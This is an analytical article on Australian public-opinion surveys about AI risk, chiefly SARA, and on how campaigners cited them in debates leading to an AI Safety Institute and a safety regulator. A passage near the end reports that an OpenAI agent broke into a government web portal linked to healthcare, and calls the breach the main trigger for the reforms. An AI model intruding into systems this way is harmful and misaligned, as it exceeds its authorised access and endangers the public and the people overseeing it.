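The second edition included questions of that kind. It surveyed 933 Australians, and the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates its technical report to 26 November 2025. Neither that announcement nor Noetel's accompanying article, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026), names Graham. The MIT AI Risk Initiative credits her with co-authoring only one survey of Australians, so her documented part in SARA is the 2024 edition.

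These are the main results that Noetel reports:

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation | 94% |
| Trust technology companies to ensure AI is safe | 23% |
| Regulation already lags behind the technology | 83% |
| Worry that government will regulate too little, rather than too much | 74% |
| Government should put managing risks ahead of driving innovation | 72% |
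| Support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% |
| Support a 50-year delay | Majority |
| Would refuse a 1% catastrophic risk in return for solving climate change and 20 more years of life | Half |

The aviation result is the highest figure but probably the least informative. Noetel writes that Australians "expect" AI to be this safe, but only 23% trust the companies to ensure safety, so "expect" must mean something closer to "demand". Few people would ask for a technology to be less safe than a plane if the question doesn't mention a trade-off. It is also hard to know what respondents were agreeing to, because the risk of flying can be measured per flight and AI has no equivalent unit.

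The delay question does include a downside. Eighty per cent of respondents would wait ten years for advanced AI if that cut the risk of catastrophe by 90 per cent. This partly answers the objection, because it shows that people can still support caution when a question includes a downside.

But respondents to this question had to assume that the chance of catastrophe was 5% and that waiting would reduce it to 0.5%. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible could still choose to wait, so the answers show what people would choose on those assumptions, not how worried they are. The question also didn't specify which medicines or jobs people would go without during the ten-year wait.

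It is also unclear how to interpret the majority support for a 50-year delay, because many of the adults who agreed to it would not live to see the technology. They may have been thinking of their grandchildren, or they may favour caution in general and have paid little attention to the number of years. A survey could help separate these explanations by giving different people different delays and levels of risk, then checking whether support falls as the trade-off gets worse.

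Support for caution is much lower when the benefits are concrete. Only half of respondents refused a 1% risk of catastrophe when offered a solution to climate change and 20 extra years of life. The risk was lower than in the delay question, which must explain part of the difference, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, this is the best evidence in either survey on the original objection, and it supports both sides. People no longer nearly all favour caution once they can see what they would be giving up, but a large share of the public refuses even a very generous offer.

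### Two answers or three

Noetel's team made respondents choose between too little and too much regulation, even if they thought the government would get it about right or had no view. The figures for the two answers, 74% and 26%, therefore add up to 100%.

Another set of surveys suggests how much the number of answer options can affect results. In Talbot Mills Research's *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026), a report for the group SafeAI, 36% of Australians chose strict rules for AI and 53% chose balanced ones when they had three options. When they had only two, 69% chose strict rules. Both results show that people lean towards stricter rules, but a politician who read only the second would think that strict rules were most voters' first choice.

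Many of these opinions also rest on little knowledge of current policy. Melbourne Business School found that 90% of Australians were unaware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, and that only 30% thought existing safeguards were adequate. In Talbot Mills Research's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), 9% had heard of the government's National AI Plan or its AI Safety Institute, a body for studying and testing advanced AI. So when 83% of SARA respondents say that regulation lags behind the technology, most of them are probably describing a general impression of government rather than judging particular laws.

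The finding on trust is better supported, because two surveys found that most Australians don't trust the industry. SARA's figure for trust was 23%. In the 2026 Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey, only 4% of respondents trusted AI companies, about the same as for social media, according to Digital Watch's *Australian privacy concerns rise as trust in AI companies falls* (2026). The gap is probably due to differences in the questions. SARA asked about technology companies in general, and about safety, while the privacy survey asked about AI companies after drawing people's attention to their personal data. Asked what stops people from using AI, 57% of SARA respondents mentioned privacy and 32% said they didn't trust the companies that make it.

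### Other Australian polls

The accounts of the two SARA editions don't report any question asked in both, so they can't show whether concern is growing. Two other pollsters did repeat their questions. The Lowy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank in Sydney, includes its question in *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). Roy Morgan, a market research company, ran its first poll with the Campaign for AI Safety (*Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems*, 2023).

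| Poll | Question | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARA | Will AI do more good or more harm? | 2024: about 40% good, 40% harm | – |
| Lowy Institute | Do AI's potential benefits to society outweigh its potential risks, or the reverse? | 2024: 45% benefits, 52% risks | 2026: 34% benefits, 64% risks |
| Roy Morgan | Does AI create more problems than it solves? | 2023: 57% yes | 2025: 65% yes |
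| SARA | How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | 2024: about 33% at least "moderately likely" | – |
| Roy Morgan | Does AI present a risk of human extinction within 20 years? | 2023: 20% yes | 2025: 25% yes |

On the general question, SARA's respondents seem no more alarmed than Lowy's were in the same year. Lowy offered two answers, while about a fifth of SARA's sample took neither side. Splitting that fifth evenly would put each side at 50%, close to Lowy's 45% and 52%. Because Lowy had no campaign to support, the similarity suggests that SARA didn't recruit unusually worried people. If SARA did exaggerate concern, it was probably through its questions about catastrophe and regulation.

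SARA's result on extinction is harder to reconcile with Roy Morgan's. Fewer people agreed in Roy Morgan's poll that AI presents "a risk" of extinction than called extinction "moderately likely" in SARA, even though someone who put the chance at 1% could agree that there is a risk. Roy Morgan asked about a 20-year period and SARA about 50 years, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Roy Morgan also polled by text message and included 16- and 17-year-olds in 2023. SARA's respondents were comparing AI with nuclear war and asteroids, which may have made them more pessimistic.

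Concern rose in both repeated polls. The share who told Lowy that the risks outweigh the benefits rose by 12 points in two years, and Charles Lyons-Jones, who oversees the Lowy poll, writes that the pattern holds across ages, levels of education and incomes. Roy Morgan found an eight-point increase, though its 2025 poll covered only people aged 18 and over. The exact level of concern is less certain. Talbot Mills reported in February 2026 that 46% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, 18 points below Lowy's figure for the same year.

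Rankings also depend on the question. Startup Daily reported a July 2025 survey by the Australian National University's National Security College in which people rated AI attacks the most serious of 15 threats (77% called them serious) and climate change the sixth (67%). In SARA, climate change ranked above AI. Both results can be right, because a cyberattack on a hospital is a serious threat to a country but is very unlikely to end humanity.

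Most of these questions present people with a danger to react to. In October 2025 Roy Morgan also let people explain in their own words why they thought AI created more problems than it solved. The most common reasons were that AI weakens critical thinking and creativity, especially among the young (20%), and that it is inaccurate and sometimes makes things up (19%). A quarter of Australians in the same poll agreed that AI presents a risk of extinction within two decades, but extinction was not one of the two most common reasons.

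## How the survey findings were used in Australian AI policy debate

Whatever the exact level of public concern, Graham and her co-authors thought the government was doing too little about it. Noetel and colleagues published their article in The Conversation on 8 March 2024, about a month after SARA closed. It is the clearest statement of Graham's public views on policy, though she shares it with two co-authors. They argued that Australians wanted a "regulation-first approach", and suggested that the government:

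- establish a dedicated AI regulator;
- establish a safety lab able to audit or monitor the most advanced systems;
- define robust standards for responsible development;
- require independent audits of high-risk systems;
- make companies liable for harms, with redress;
- spend more public money on safety research;
- involve the public in decisions about AI governance.

Noetel and colleagues contrasted this with the government's interim response, published that January after a consultation on AI. They described the government's plans for a voluntary safety standard, voluntary labels on AI material and an advisory body, along with stronger laws on privacy, online safety and disinformation.

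The government was less committed to voluntary measures than that suggests. The Senate report *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) notes that ministers had also said their immediate focus would be considering mandatory safeguards. In September 2024 they proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. This brought policy closer to what SARA's respondents wanted, but it doesn't show that the survey influenced the government, because the guardrails were developed from a consultation held in mid-2023, before the survey existed.

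Some of the recommendations also go further than the survey. The 86% figure supports a regulator, and at least a quarter of respondents had put audits and liability among their top three priorities. The article gives no survey result for a safety lab or research funding, which are the authors' own ideas for meeting a general wish for safety.

### Campaigners and the Senate

The Senate set up its committee on adopting AI later that month. The charity Good Ancestors used the inquiry to argue for an AI Safety Institute that would evaluate advanced systems, drive research and work with other countries. Its page on the inquiry, *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*, refers to "overwhelming public concern" and links to a "representative survey" of Australian adults' perceptions of AI risk. The survey is unnamed but is very likely SARA.

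The survey is easier to identify in an August 2024 press release by Australians for AI Safety, *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*. The group cited University of Queensland research finding that 80% of Australians "think AI risk is a global priority", and added that "most respondents" wanted the government to focus on preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes.

Both claims are less precise than the survey. The 80% agreed with a statement about human extinction, not about AI risk in general. The researchers' own summary, *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, describes preventing such outcomes as the top priority, which does not show that "most respondents" chose it. An option can come first without a majority, especially when people pick three.

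By 2025 the campaigners' argument had become more economic. In the *Australian AI Policy White Paper*, Good Ancestors cited the 86% figure for a new regulatory body, but mainly argued that mistrust was slowing AI adoption and that safety measures would lead to billions of dollars in growth. Good Ancestors asked for a safety institute, an Australian AI Act and a more specific safety standard.

Greg Sadler runs Good Ancestors and is also the spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety, so all three citations come from closely connected campaigns and don't amount to wide independent uptake.

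The Senate committee received 245 public submissions and reported in November 2024. In its passage on catastrophic risk, it cited an account of the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety that Australia had signed in 2023. The account came from Good Ancestors, a charity that had used SARA in its campaigning. The committee also described public trust in AI as low, relying on the government's 2023 discussion paper. It didn't cite SARA in either passage.

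The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence recommended dedicated, economy-wide legislation for high-risk uses of AI, with general-purpose models explicitly included in the list of high-risk uses. None of its 13 recommendations was for a safety institute. In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, the independent senator Pocock (2024) quoted Sadler's evidence and asked the government to fund a national AI safety centre in the next budget. His request is the clearest sign of the campaign in the Senate's work, but again he cited Sadler's testimony rather than the survey.

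The two Coalition senators on the committee, McGrath and Reynolds, dissented. In *Dissenting report*, they did not necessarily oppose an AI Act, but wanted one only as a "last resort", to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws couldn't. They thought such an Act would "invariably" harm productivity. They also called the government's inaction on AI "a disgrace", so they disagreed with the majority more about the type of law than about whether the risks were serious.

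### The AI Safety Institute

On 25 November 2025 the industry minister, Tim Ayres, announced an Australian AI Safety Institute, due to begin work by early 2026, as reported in Cyber Daily's *Albanese government to stand up new Australian AI Safety Institute*. The campaign group Australians for AI Safety responded the same day in *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), writing that the announcement "responds to public demand" and citing the second SARA. The group pointed to the low trust in technology companies and to the 90% of respondents who said they would trust AI more if Australia had a safety institute working to understand the risks.

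The timing makes it hard to credit this survey with the decision. The group dated the findings to that same month, and the university dates the technical report to 26 November, the day after the announcement. Officials might have seen results earlier, but a government doesn't usually design and fund an institute in a few weeks. Sadler credited the experts and citizens who had signed letters, made submissions and contacted MPs. Australia also had another reason to act because, as the campaigners had pointed out in 2024, it was a party to the Seoul Declaration, whose participants undertook to "create or expand" such institutes.

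The 90% figure is weak evidence of demand for an institute in particular if nearly everyone approves of every safeguard. In January 2026 Noetel wrote that nine in ten Australians would trust AI more with mandatory safety testing, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, although the survey may have asked about each measure separately. People also have to hear of an institute before it can change their minds, and few Australians had heard of this one by February 2026.

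Noetel and Saeri welcomed the announcement with conditions. Noetel wanted a leader who focused on frontier AI and had credibility in Silicon Valley. Saeri wanted a clear mission centred on severe or catastrophic harm, and enough money to hire scarce staff and test frontier systems. The campaigners gave the British institute's budget as £66 million a year. The Australian Government (2026) has since reported funding of A$29.8 million over four years for its own institute, or about A$7.5 million a year. The British figure is nearly nine times as large, even before converting pounds to Australian dollars.

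### Regulation as a last resort

The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, shares McGrath and Reynolds' view that AI laws should come last, calling AI-specific regulation a "last resort". As Noetel summarises its reasoning, poorly designed rules could slow innovation and squander productivity gains, so it's better to rely on existing privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination laws. The Australian Institute of Company Directors told the Senate committee that the commission had also recommended against rules that are stricter than other countries' or inconsistent with them.

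This position allows for new regulation, but only after the government checks what existing law covers. A lender that turns people down because of their race is discriminating whether a person or a model makes the decision, so a separate AI rule could add compliance costs without protecting anyone further.

The argument is weaker for harms that a court can't put right afterwards, such as the release of a pathogen with a model's help. The government had accepted in its January 2024 interim response that existing laws do not adequately prevent AI-related harms before they occur.

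Noetel replied to the commission on 27 January 2026, using SARA 2025 to argue that mistrust, not regulation, was holding back adoption. This is his best point because it addresses the commission's own concern, the economy. But the most common reason people gave for not using AI was privacy, which the government could address by strengthening the existing Privacy Act. That result fits the commission's approach at least as well as Noetel's. The survey also covered users, while much of the commission's worry is about the firms that would have to comply with any regulation.

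His second argument was that most Australians worry that AI will be regulated too little and think regulation is already behind. Those findings show that the public wants more done, but not whether people want an AI Act or better enforcement of existing laws.

### Four thousand times riskier than flying

Noetel's third argument was that AI falls far short of the aviation-level safety that SARA's respondents wanted. He put the risk of dying on a flight at one in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year, and wrote that expert forecasters consider AI at least 4,000 times riskier. He compared that level of risk to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

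Multiplying 150 by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year. That is about 1,640 a day, or five airliners with some 330 people on each, so the image matches the multiple. (Noetel also wrote "1 every 4 hours", which would make six.)

The forecasts behind the multiple are harder to convert into a number of deaths. Noetel cited a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, but the article doesn't show the calculation or give a death toll for a catastrophe, and the result depends almost entirely on that toll. The table uses the lowest forecast, 2%, and assumes a population of eight billion and 75 years to 2100.

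| What the 2% chance covers | Expected deaths over 75 years | Average per year | Compared with aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of humanity dies | 16 million | 213,000 | 1,400 times |
| 0.4% chance of extinction, 1.6% chance that a tenth of humanity dies | 44.8 million | 597,000 | 4,000 times |
| Everyone dies | 160 million | 2.1 million | 14,000 times |

The middle row only illustrates how someone could reach Noetel's figure. The 0.4% chance of extinction, the rarest outcome, accounts for 71% of the expected deaths. Forecasters have the least evidence to go on when they estimate that kind of probability, and halving the 0.4% figure would reduce the multiple to about 2,700.

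An average of this kind is a legitimate way to compare risks, and it stops people from dismissing a disaster just because it is unlikely. Even if the forecasters overstated the danger a hundredfold, AI would still be 40 times riskier than flying by this measure.

The figure of 600,000 deaths a year is an average. On a 2% forecast, there is a 98% chance that the catastrophe never happens and a 2% chance that it kills hundreds of millions of people or more, and neither outcome means 600,000 deaths each year. Aviation, by contrast, kills some people in most years, and investigators can study each crash and prevent the next. Noetel's statement that Australians "currently face" the equivalent of five crashes a day is misleading because the forecast covers the rest of the century and the figure of 600,000 covers the whole world.

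The two risks also differ in how quickly anyone could discover a mistake. If five airliners were crashing every day, everyone would know within a day. If AI carried a 2% risk of catastrophe spread evenly to 2100, there would still be a 99.7% chance of ten years without one, so a quiet decade would provide very little evidence about whether the forecast was right.

Averaging can make the danger look smaller as well as larger. It counts extinction as eight billion separate deaths, leaving out everyone who might have lived later and the fact that no one could learn from the accident. Someone who cares about those things would find the multiple of 4,000 too low. For policy, the probabilities and assumed death tolls are more useful than the multiple alone, because readers can see which of them to dispute.

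### From existing laws to a regulator

The government at first stayed close to the Productivity Commission's position. In its response to the Senate report, tabled on 1 April 2026, it wrote that established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks, and that the new institute "will not be a regulator". The response doesn't mention SARA. It does link preventing harm to public trust, as Noetel and the campaigners had, but the government had already connected trust with adoption in its 2023 discussion paper.

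Policy then changed quickly. In July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised mandatory AI standards in law by early 2027. CommBank's *PM says 'world-first' AI standards to become law within a year* (2026) reports that he compared AI's effect on society with that of commercial air travel a century ago. He was talking about the scale of the change, and aviation is a common comparison, so the remark is not good evidence that he was drawing on SARA's aviation question.

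On 20 August Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The committee began as a Coalition initiative that the government agreed to support, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). Its 13 areas of inquiry included the adequacy of existing laws, and submissions closed on 14 September.

That month Australians learned that in June an OpenAI agent had broken into a government web portal linked to the healthcare system. The joint committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October, recommending that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee cited the breach as evidence that Australia needed stronger safeguards. The committee also wanted companies to give security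 agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

On 10 November Albanese announced an AI safety regulator with the power to impose "significant penalties". According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the joint committee made more than 40 recommendations in its final report later that month. They included a permanent parliamentary committee on AI and a safety regulator, and the committee noted that Albanese had already announced the regulator.

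By then most of what Noetel, Saeri and Graham had asked for in March 2024 had some counterpart in government plans:

| Recommendation in March 2024 | Closest government step by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dedicated regulator | AI safety regulator, announced |
| Safety lab | AI Safety Institute, to monitor and test frontier models |
| Robust standards | Mandatory standards, planned for early 2027 |
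| Independent audits | Independent evaluation of companies' models, announced |
| Liability and redress | Proposed offence of failing to prevent harm, which would punish companies but not compensate victims |
| More safety research | Part of the institute's work |
| Public involvement | Submissions to the joint committee |

Several of these are still promises. Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that followed the breach, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review only asks officials to consider deadlines for reporting incidents. The review sets no reporting rule or start date.

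The breach explains the timing of the regulator much better than the surveys do. Both editions of SARA were available in April 2026, when the government was still relying on existing laws and a non-regulatory institute. Seven months later, after an AI system had broken into a government website, the government announced the regulator. The breach can't explain everything, since Albanese had promised mandatory standards in July, before the public knew about the breach. Polls may have helped by showing ministers that tougher rules would be popular. But Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) traces the reforms to the hack and the review that followed, and doesn't mention public opinion.
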